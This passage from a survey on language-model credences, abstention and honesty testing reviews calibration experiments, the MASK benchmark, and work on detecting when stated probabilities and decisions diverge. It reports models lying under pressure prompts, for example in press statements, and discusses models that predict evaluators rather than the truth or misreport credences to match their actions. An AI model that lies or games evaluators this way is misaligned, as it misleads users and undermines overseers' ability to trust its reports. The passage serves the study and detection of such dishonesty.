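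The correction doesn't always carry over to new questions, either. When Moon recalibrated on one set of trivia questions and used the result on a second set, on less well-known subjects, the program answered too often at a threshold of 0.75 and scored below 0. These models, then, both had poor credences and failed to apply the threshold to them.

### Training the decision or the credences

Moon trained OLMo 3 to decide for itself whether to answer, using examples of when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It then answered 31% of questions at 0.5, but only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 0.3, which it had not seen in training. Adding the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to more than 90%. A version trained on four thresholds answered less as the threshold rose, and scored above 0 at thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, which were not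 in its training. But the same instruction still made it answer almost everything.

Terven and colleagues compared training the decision with improving the credences. They used Qwen3-14B and tested it at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, neither of which appeared in training. On 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 500 from NQ-Open, which it had not trained on, the results were:

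| Method | TriviaQA score | Questions answered | Answers wrong | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | −0.14 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.28 |
| Reinforcement learning (best of four versions) | 0.01 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.02 |
| Program using the model's own probabilities | −0.08 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.23 |
| Program using recalibrated probabilities | 0.02 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.03 |
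| Program using a trained selector | 0.04 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.01 |

The second and third columns of figures are for TriviaQA.

In reinforcement learning, the model tries several replies to a question, and training makes the replies that score above the others more likely. If every reply is an answer, this teaches the model little about the threshold τ, because raising τ lowers all the scores by the same amount and leaves their differences unchanged. The model can learn what the threshold is for only from a mixture of answers and abstentions. After training, raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions answered by only about 2 percentage points. The reduction was about the same in a version whose rewards did not depend on the stated threshold. The differences among the four versions varied too much between training runs to establish that any of the changes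 helped.

In the last three rows, a program applies the threshold correctly, so any remaining problem lies in the credences. The model's own probabilities were far too high, and applying the threshold to them directly lost a little over half as many points as the model lost by deciding for itself. Overconfidence could therefore explain part of the model's poor score in the first row.

Recalibration turned the loss into a small gain but couldn't improve discrimination, because it left the ranking of the answers unchanged. At a threshold of 0.85, the recalibrated program answered only two of 2,000 questions. The selector is a second copy of the model, trained on 8,000 answers to recognise which were right. It raised discrimination from 0.78 to 0.85, and with it the program answered 21% of the questions at the same 0.85 threshold. About 11% of those answers were wrong, within the 15% that the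 threshold allows.

On NQ-Open, however, 34% of the selector's answers at the same threshold were wrong. Its credences were too high for unfamiliar questions, just as in Moon's experiment. Strict grading may account for part of this, because it counted some correct answers as wrong for not matching the expected wording. Correcting a sample of the grades brought the selector's average on NQ-Open close to 0, while its advantage on TriviaQA hardly changed.

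### Committing on a lower probability

A credence of 0.6 can reflect evidence that clearly supports 0.6, or an average of estimates that disagree. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, represent the disagreement as a range of probabilities. They train five slightly different versions of a model and take the lowest and highest probability that any version gives to each answer. The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lowest probability is above the highest probability of every rival. Otherwise, it returns all the answers that no rival beats in this way.

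Suppose five versions of the mechanic give the battery a probability between 0.45 and 0.65, the starter motor between 0.20 and 0.40, and the fuel pump between 0.10 and 0.20. The mechanic commits to the battery because its lowest probability, 0.45, is above the starter motor's highest, 0.40. If one version gave the starter motor 0.50, the two ranges would overlap and the mechanic would conclude only "the battery or the starter motor". The mechanic's strongest belief can therefore leave several answers open, which ordinary grading doesn't allow.

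This rule has no threshold for how probable an answer must be. If the five versions agree completely, it reduces to the rule that Lin and Kelly exclude as opinionated, which selects the most probable answer however small its lead. It can therefore recommend an answer that loses points on average. Manchingal and colleagues also give a version for graded tests. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses κ, the system answers only when the lowest probability that any version gives the answer is at least κ/(1 + κ). This maximises its expected score according to the most pessimistic version. With κ = 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the mechanic in the first example would abstain even if the five credences in the battery averaged 0.57.

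On multiple-choice questions, the rule without a threshold committed to an answer 73% to 91% of the time, and 89% to 98% of those answers were right. In another test, the system answered questions about a passage of text. When Manchingal and colleagues replaced the passage with a wrong one, the version built on the model Gemma-2-9B committed to an answer on 3.6% of questions, down from 47.6%.

Much of the benefit comes from having five versions rather than from using the lowest probability. When each method answered the 80% of these passage questions it was most confident about, the Gemma system was right 85.0% of the time, compared with 84.5% for averaging the same five versions and 79.5% for the best method using a single untuned model. Using the lowest probability helps more with deciding when to abstain.

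A program again applies the rule, so these results concern the quality of the credences and don't show that a model can apply a threshold itself. Also, if all five versions that produce the range of credences have learned the same mistake, even the lowest credence will be high and the system will commit to a falsehood.

### Answering without believing

When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini never to abstain, the share of questions it left unanswered fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. If it did equally well on the questions it had already been answering, only about 9% of the extra answers were right. Under grading by accuracy alone, giving them was still rational because a 9% chance of a point is better than none, so it would be strange to conclude that the model believed them all.

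With a credence of 0.60, the mechanic should name the battery when τ is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.75. Changing the grading gives the mechanic no evidence about the car, so it shouldn't change what the mechanic believes. An abstention can also mislead about belief. Someone with a credence of 0.85 should say "I don't know" when τ is 0.9, though many people would count 0.85 as enough for belief.

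Holguín holds that to think something is just to guess it, and so could say that a forced answer expresses a thought, though not one to assert without qualification. But a guess on a test often looks like an unqualified assertion. Someone who sees only the answer "September 30" can't tell whether the model was confident or just guessed to avoid leaving a blank.

Yona and colleagues therefore recommend a third option besides answering and abstaining: answering in words that match the model's confidence. They define a hallucination as a confident error, so a wrong answer offered as a guess doesn't count as one. The wording has to vary with the model's confidence in each answer, because if a model hedges every answer, users can't tell which ones to check.

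Inferring a model's credences from its choices is even harder if the model doesn't follow the grading rule. A rational agent would abstain at a threshold of 0.75 only if its credence were at most 0.75, but most of the models that Moon tested may abstain merely because the prompt mentions abstaining. Moon calls the reply that a model gives when told never to abstain its "belief answer", but this is at best the answer in which the model has the highest credence. That credence may still be far too low to make belief reasonable.

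## Testing a language model's honesty by comparing answers with credences

When a language model says something false, it may be mistaken or guessing because the grading rewards guesses. It has lied only if it believed something else. To catch a lie, a tester therefore needs to know what the model asserted and what it believed, and needs a rule for when the two conflict. A tester who can measure only credences must also decide which credences amount to belief. For example, a model that has a credence of 0.70 that a drug is safe but says it has no opinion is hiding a belief only if 0.70 is high enough to count as belief.

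### How MASK scores lies

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, avoid credences by asking the model what it believes when it has no reason to lie. They define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intention that somebody accept it as true. Their 1,500 examples each concern a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. Each example puts the model under pressure to say something false, for instance in a press statement. The scoring works as follows:

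1. The model responds to the pressure prompt, and a second language model records what the response asserts about the proposition.
2. Unless the prompt itself supplied the facts, the testers ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms. If it is a yes-or-no matter, they add two indirect questions.
3. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. If they conflict or the model doesn't know, it has no belief.
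4. A program counts a lie if the assertion contradicts the belief. Evasive responses and cases without a belief don't count as lies.

Ren and colleagues tested models available by early 2025. Four of them show the range of results:

| Model | Honest | Lied | Accurate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 78.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 82.2% |
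| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 23.0% |

In the remaining cases, the model evaded the question or had no belief. This explains how the very small Llama model had the lowest rates of both lying and honesty. It also complicates the finding that models trained with more computing power lied more often, because small models have fewer beliefs to contradict. When Ren and colleagues excluded the cases without a belief, the trend weakened but didn't disappear.

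The scoring seems fairly reliable. It agreed with hand-assigned labels in 86.4% of 150 sampled examples. When the testers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier response had been true, its answer matched the scoring in 83.6% of cases.

In MASK, each model's own threshold for giving a definite answer determines whether it counts as having a belief. A model that always gives the most likely answer could reply consistently at a credence of 0.55, and would count as believing that answer. A model that replied "I'm not sure" at a credence of 0.90 would count as having no belief, so nothing it said under pressure could count as a lie.

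### Honesty as giving the most probable answer

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines honesty in terms of credences. An answer is honest if the model considers no other answer more probable. By this definition, a football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman and calls a player offside is honest, although the call is wrong.

By this definition, the less certain mechanic, whose credence that the battery has failed is 0.40, is honest in answering "the battery" when asked which part has failed and "no" when asked "Is it the battery?" A tester who treated one answer as the mechanic's belief and the other as an assertion would wrongly conclude that the mechanic had lied.

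Friedl and colleagues point out that a question put to somebody who is uncertain can have several meanings. Suppose that replacing the battery takes one hour, the starter motor two and the pump four, and the owner asks the less certain mechanic how long the repair will take. The honest reply depends on what the owner wants to know:

| What the owner wants | Honest reply |
|---|---|
| An outright belief, if the mechanic has one | Depends on the rule for belief |
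| Credences | 0.40 for one hour, 0.35 for two, 0.25 for four |
| The expected value | 2.1 hours |
| A best guess | One hour |

Friedl and colleagues adopt the last reading and say that the other readings would require a different definition of honesty. Their choice makes honesty easy to define, but it means a model can't honestly decline to answer when its best guess is poor.

When a question has finitely many possible answers, giving one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one is enough to favour the most probable answer, so it might seem that developers could produce honest models this way. Friedl and colleagues cite a theorem by Claudio Heinrich that no scoring rule makes reporting the most probable value the best policy, but that theorem concerns continuous quantities.

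The greater difficulty is that a model could learn different policies from such rewards. Suppose engineers reward a model for correctly saying whether pieces of code work. The model might learn to give its own best answer, or to predict what the engineers will accept. Both policies earn the same rewards as long as the engineers are right, but they lead to different answers about code with a bug too subtle for the engineers to find. Friedl and colleagues prove that if training doesn't favour one equally capable model over another, it may produce the one that predicts the evaluator, even if the evaluator made no mistakes during training. Good behaviour in training therefore doesn't establish that a model is honest.

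### Could the reported credences explain the decisions?

One can also compare a model's stated probabilities with its decisions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask a model for probabilities and, in separate conversations, for decisions. They then test whether a roughly rational agent with those credences could have made those decisions.

Their class of "near-rational" agents is broad. Such an agent may choose at random, but it sets the probability q_a of each action a so as to maximise

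Σ q_a × EU(a) − C(q),

where EU(a) is the action's expected utility given the agent's credences, and C(q) is a cost that depends only on the choice probabilities. The cost function has to be strictly convex, which gives the agent a single best set of probabilities. One such cost makes the agent usually choose the best action but sometimes choose others, especially when they are nearly as good. Another penalises the agent for departing from a default policy.

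The tester doesn't need to know the agent's utilities, but they may depend only on the action and the true state of the world. Otherwise, one could explain any behaviour by saying that the agent likes doing whatever it did in each case.

The first test is for conditional independence, which means that among cases with the same reported credence, the agent's action should give no further information about the truth. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of illness for each of 100 patients, and 30 are ill. It diagnoses the illness in 40 patients, of whom 20 have it, and clears the other 60, of whom 10 have it. The reports are accurate on average, but half of the diagnosed patients are ill and only a sixth of the others. The model's decisions therefore drew on information that its reports left out.

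A near-rational agent whose reports were its real credences couldn't reliably produce this pattern. Its choice probabilities depend on the case only through its credence, so it is equally likely to diagnose each of the 100 patients, and those it diagnoses differ from those it clears only by chance. If the pattern persists in a large enough sample, no agent in the class holds the reported credences, whatever its utilities and cost function. Yamin and colleagues show that the argument also covers agents who fear losses more than they value gains, as long as their choices depend on the case only through their credences.

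The other test, for cyclic monotonicity, checks that credences move actions in a sensible direction. Take any sets of credences b₁, …, b_M and arrange them in a circle, so that b₁ follows b_M. If q(b) lists the agent's choice probabilities at credences b and v(b) lists the expected utilities of the actions, then

Σ q(b_m) · (v(b_m) − v(b_{m+1})) ≥ 0.

If we judged each set of choices by the next set of credences round the circle, instead of by its own, the total expected utility would not rise.

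The test is simpler when there are only two possible states, such as ill and healthy. For each action, d_a is how much more the action is worth if the patient is ill than if healthy. As the reported probability of illness rises, the average of d_a over the model's choices must not fall. The tester doesn't know these numbers, so a program searches for values that would make the average rise, and the model fails if there are none.

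Yamin and colleagues prove that, without assuming anything about utilities, testers can learn nothing more from the reports, decisions and outcomes than they can from the two tests. If a model passes both, some agent with the reported credences would behave as the model does, although the cost function may have to be convex but not strictly convex. The model itself may not have those credences, because, as Yamin and colleagues acknowledge, a sophisticated model could misreport its credences and act to match.

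### What the medical tests found

Yamin and colleagues gave four models descriptions of patients who might have heart disease or diabetes, and of infants with a fever or persistent crying. For each patient, a model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, the decisions contained information about the patient's condition that the reported probability lacked. To see how much this mattered, Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's condition from the report alone and then from the report and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the average squared error by these amounts:

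| Model | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% |

The margins of error for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1 included zero. Averaged over the models, the gap was largest for heart disease, at 16.3%, and smallest for fever, at 2.1%. Recalibrating the reports didn't restore conditional independence.

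The models did better on monotonicity. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed, six were consistent with a weaker version in which the average may stay level, and one, Llama on fever, failed. So the models' reports were incomplete, but their decisions usually moved in the right direction.

A model can violate conditional independence without lying. A model that reports credences of 0.27 and 0.33 both as 0.30 will do so if its decisions use the unrounded credences. A model could also fail because it reasoned differently in the two conversations and reached a different credence in each.

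### One credence behind sixteen answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) treats each response as an imperfect sign of an underlying credence to allow for such noise. Smolin and Wilder asked nine models to assess patients for kidney disease, identify the werewolf in transcripts of a party game, and predict the results of social science experiments. For each of 500 cases in each domain, a model gave three probability reports and made 13 yes-or-no decisions. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single credence from some of these responses and used it to predict the others.

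This worked well for the most capable models. Given two cases in which a model had responded differently, the predictions put them in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Using two underlying numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, a single numerical report also predicted over 90% as well as all the other responses combined, measured by how far ordering accuracy exceeded chance. Weaker models were less predictable, and their reports predicted their decisions less well.

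Smolin and Wilder also described equivalent decisions in three ways. For example, they told a model to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least a third, told it that missing a case was twice as bad as screening a healthy person, or offered it a bet that would gain two points if the patient was ill and lose one otherwise. All three imply a threshold of one third. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds they illustrate, came close to the intended thresholds, but weaker models often needed more confidence to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision. This is a better result than Moon found for small models, which hardly responded to a stated threshold.

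Once Smolin and Wilder accounted for the inferred credence, the strongest models' decisions gave little further information about the truth. That is encouraging, but the test is easier than Yamin and colleagues' because Smolin and Wilder had inferred the credence from those same decisions.

They also found that credences can vary between conversations. They had two models reason about each case several times, then made copies of each piece of reasoning and asked the model for a probability after each copy. Typically, about half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences in the reasoning. So a probability from one conversation may differ from the credence behind a decision in another, even if the model reports honestly in both.

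### How stable are a model's beliefs?

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) turn Leitgeb's idea into a score between 0 and 1. A belief's graded stability is the share of other propositions, among those the model doesn't disbelieve, that would leave the belief's probability above the threshold if they were true.

For example, take the mechanic with credences of 0.60, 0.22 and 0.18 and a Lockean threshold of 0.75. The mechanic believes that the pump is fine, at 0.82, and that the starter motor is fine, at 0.78. Each belief has four other propositions to face:

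| Given that | Pump is fine | Starter motor is fine |
|---|---|---|
| The battery is flat | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The other of these two parts is fine | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| The battery is charged | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| One of the three parts has failed | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Graded stability | 3/4 | 2/4 |

The beliefs are almost equally probable, but the one about the pump is more stable.

Dies and colleagues estimated such scores for 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They trained probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, to estimate how strongly the model treats a statement as true, false or neither. They estimated conditional probabilities by applying a probe to sentences of the form "Given x, P". The typical model's average stability was 0.88 for statements about where cities are, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for what drugs treat. A belief's probability predicted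 less than half of the variation in its stability.

The scores were also somewhat related to behaviour. Dies and colleagues paired equally probable beliefs and challenged the model's answer about each one three times. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's confidence moved more for the less stable beliefs. But the margin of error included zero in 24 of the 36, and in one the effect clearly went the other way.

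A high score doesn't make a belief stable in Leitgeb's sense, because Leitgeb allows no exceptions and also considers combinations of propositions. The probes' threshold can also be below 1/2. But the measure matters for honesty tests, because a model that changes its answer under pressure may also have changed its belief. Ren and colleagues try to rule this out by avoiding prompts that claim to offer new evidence. A tester could also ask for the model's belief again after the pressure, and be more cautious about calling a reversal a lie if the belief had low stability.

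### Honest models that fail and dishonest models that pass

What follows is an inference from these tests and the rules for belief, not a finding of any of the papers.

Suppose a tester uses one fixed threshold for belief and calls a model dishonest if it asserts something with a credence below the threshold, or denies believing something with a credence at or above it. A model that follows the stability rule with r = 0.5 and reports its beliefs honestly can, like the more certain and the less certain mechanic, assert that the battery is flat at a credence of 0.60 yet deny believing that the starter motor is fine at 0.65.

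The assertion counts as a lie under any threshold above 0.60, and the denial counts as concealment under any threshold of 0.65 or lower. Every fixed threshold therefore classifies at least one honest answer as dishonest. The odds rule has the same problem, since under it a proposition with a credence of 0.82 can be permissible to believe in one case and impermissible in another.

The test becomes too lenient if the tester can choose a separate threshold for each proposition. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.95 that a product is defective but tells a buyer that it has no opinion. The tester can excuse this by setting the threshold for "defective" at 0.97. If the model instead says that the product is sound, the tester can excuse that by setting the threshold for "sound" at 0.04. Dorst's ban on believing both a proposition and its negation doesn't prevent this, because it allows this pair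 of thresholds. Lin and Kelly's most general rule, which has a separate odds threshold for each pair of answers, gives the tester similar freedom.

The tester therefore has to choose a rule before seeing the answers that might be lies. Isolated yes-or-no questions won't identify the model's own rule, because the rules can all give the same answers to them. Yamin and colleagues and Smolin and Wilder studied decisions that each depend on whether one thing is true or false. Such decisions can show that a threshold describes a model's behaviour well, but not that the model would use a threshold when there are three possible answers.

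### Why conditional independence can survive

Yamin and colleagues' first test is kinder to honest models that don't use a threshold. Suppose a model follows the odds rule with t = 3, and the tester asks only for its credence that the pump is fine. In 1,000 cases its credences in the three faults are 0.60, 0.22 and 0.18, and in another 1,000 they are 0.41, 0.41 and 0.18. It reports 0.82 every time, but asserts that the pump is fine only in the first group. The table shows how often the pump might really be fine:

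| Credences | What the model says | If calibrated over all three answers | If not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.22, 0.18 | The pump is fine | 820 | 900 |
| 0.41, 0.41, 0.18 | No opinion | 820 | 740 |

Calibration over all three answers means that, among cases with the same three credences, each part fails at a rate equal to the model's credence that it fails. The pump is then fine in 82% of these cases, whether or not the model asserts that it is. The model's assertions add no information beyond its reported credences, and it passes the test.

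In the last column, the pump is still fine in 82% of the 2,000 cases, so the reports look perfectly calibrated. But the pump is fine in 90% of the cases where the model answers that it is, and in 74% of the cases where the model doesn't, so the model fails the test even though it reported its credence honestly.

If the tester asks for all three credences, the model passes in both columns. The odds rule determines what the model says from those credences, so its assertion adds no information to them. The tester also needs all three to check which part failed. Even in the calibrated column, the battery is at fault in 60% of the cases where the model speaks and 41% of those where it doesn't, and the tester can't explain that difference from a single report of 0.82.

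The monotonicity test is harder to pass. If the tester treats each statement of belief as an action, a model that follows the odds rule on a three-answer question will fail given enough varied credences, because no fixed utilities that distinguish its verdicts can explain them. A model that follows the stability rule can pass the weaker version of the test, since its partial answers can all be tied. By Yamin and colleagues' theorem, no agent in their class would hold the odds-rule model's credences and make its statements. This doesn't show that the model misreported its credences, because it might form beliefs in a way that doesn't maximise expected utility.

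### A better test

A better test would use questions with at least three answers and ask for a credence in each. The five rules below all have a threshold of 0.75 on yes-or-no questions, but with the same settings they come apart on the mechanic's question:

| Credences | Lockean | Levi | Goodman and Salow | Stability | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.22, 0.18 | Not H2; not H3 | No opinion | H1 or H2 | No opinion | H1 or H2 |
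| 0.41, 0.41, 0.18 | Not H3 | No opinion | H1 or H2 | No opinion | No opinion |
| 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | Not H2; not H3 | H1 | No opinion | No opinion | H1 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | Not H3 | H1 or H2 | H1 or H2 | H1 or H2 | H1 or H2 |

The last row distinguishes a model that follows the stability rule from one that never commits. A real model's answers would be less regular, so a tester would need many cases and have to allow for some random variation.

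The tester should first check that the model's credences are coherent, because incoherent ones give no clear starting point for applying a rule. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes measuring how much money a bettor could be sure of winning from a model at its stated probabilities. Suppose a model gives the three faults probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.25, which add up to 1.15. A bettor who sells it equal bets on all three gains 5 cents for every dollar staked, whichever part has failed. A program can find the best set of bets without knowing the true answers. Andrews notes that coherent credences can still be badly wrong or dishonest.

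The tester can also tell a model that the pump works and ask again for its credences and beliefs. After learning this, the less certain mechanic would conclude that the battery is at fault under the stability rule with r = 0.5, but would still consider the starter motor a possible cause under the odds rule with t = 3. If the model's beliefs change in a way that fits its new credences, the change is evidence of which rule it follows and does not indicate dishonesty.

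The tester should also change how the question divides the possibilities. A model that follows the stability rule can honestly say that the battery is flat, yet have no opinion on whether it is once the question also asks when it went flat. Every prompt should therefore state the possible answers, and the tester should compare a belief only with an assertion about the same question. The prompt should also make clear whether it asks for a best guess or an outright belief.

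The tester can use Smolin and Wilder's method of copying to prevent differences in reasoning from looking like dishonesty. The model reasons about the case once, then one copy reports its credences and another states its belief. Neither copy sees the other's answer, so the model can't adjust one answer to fit the other.

After estimating the model's rule on neutral questions, the tester can give the model a reason to mislead. Suppose a model normally says that the pump is fine only when another fault is more than three times as probable as a pump fault. If, when writing for the pump's manufacturer, it starts saying so when the other fault is only 1.5 times as probable, the change is evidence of dishonesty. The tester has to keep the stakes for the listener the same, because Dorst and Leitgeb both allow stakes to affect what it is rational to believe. The tester would still miss dishonesty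 in a model that also misreported its credences to match its answers.

### Do language models have credences at all?

Comparing a model's answers with its credences assumes that it has something like credences. Murray Shanahan argues that a basic language model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what training selects for with how the model achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans track the truth in many areas because doing so helped them reproduce. Tracking the truth could likewise help a model predict text.

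This makes credences in models possible but doesn't establish that they exist. Economists often measure people's credences by paying them for accurate forecasts, but Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. They recommend looking for an internal representation of truth. To count as belief-like, it should be accurate, coherent and uniform across topics, and the model should use it in deciding what to say. A representation can meet these requirements to different degrees. Yamin and colleagues' tests, which don't require looking inside the model or paying it, offer some evidence of use.

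Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, raise a different doubt, that a model trained only to predict text might represent the world without believing anything. A belief is defective if it is false, but such a model's internal states are defective only if they lead to bad predictions. Similarly, a person who isn't a chef can imagine being one without making a mistake. Hofweber and colleagues answer that later training can reward truthfulness and so make some of these states defective if they are false.

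Their answer is less secure if human raters provide the reward. Raters can reward only what they judge to be true, and Friedl and colleagues' theorem shows that a model trained this way may learn to predict those judgments rather than the truth. By Hofweber and colleagues' reasoning, the standard for the model's internal states might then be the raters' approval. But to predict what raters will accept, the model may still need its own estimate of the truth, which is what an honesty test would be meant to measure.

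The measurements give some support to both sides. Dies and colleagues found that at most 0.21% of the probability estimates they checked were exactly coherent, though most needed only small corrections to become so, typically 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points. They treat the numbers as estimates of how strongly a model's internal states support a statement, and don't claim to have observed its credences. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models believe anything.

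The tests can be useful even if that dispute isn't settled. Suppose one number predicts what a capable model will report and decide across many prompts, and the model's statements depart from that number only when it has a reason to mislead. Users then have grounds to distrust those statements, whatever we call the number. If a weak model's responses don't fit any single number, there may be nothing definite for its statements to misrepresent.
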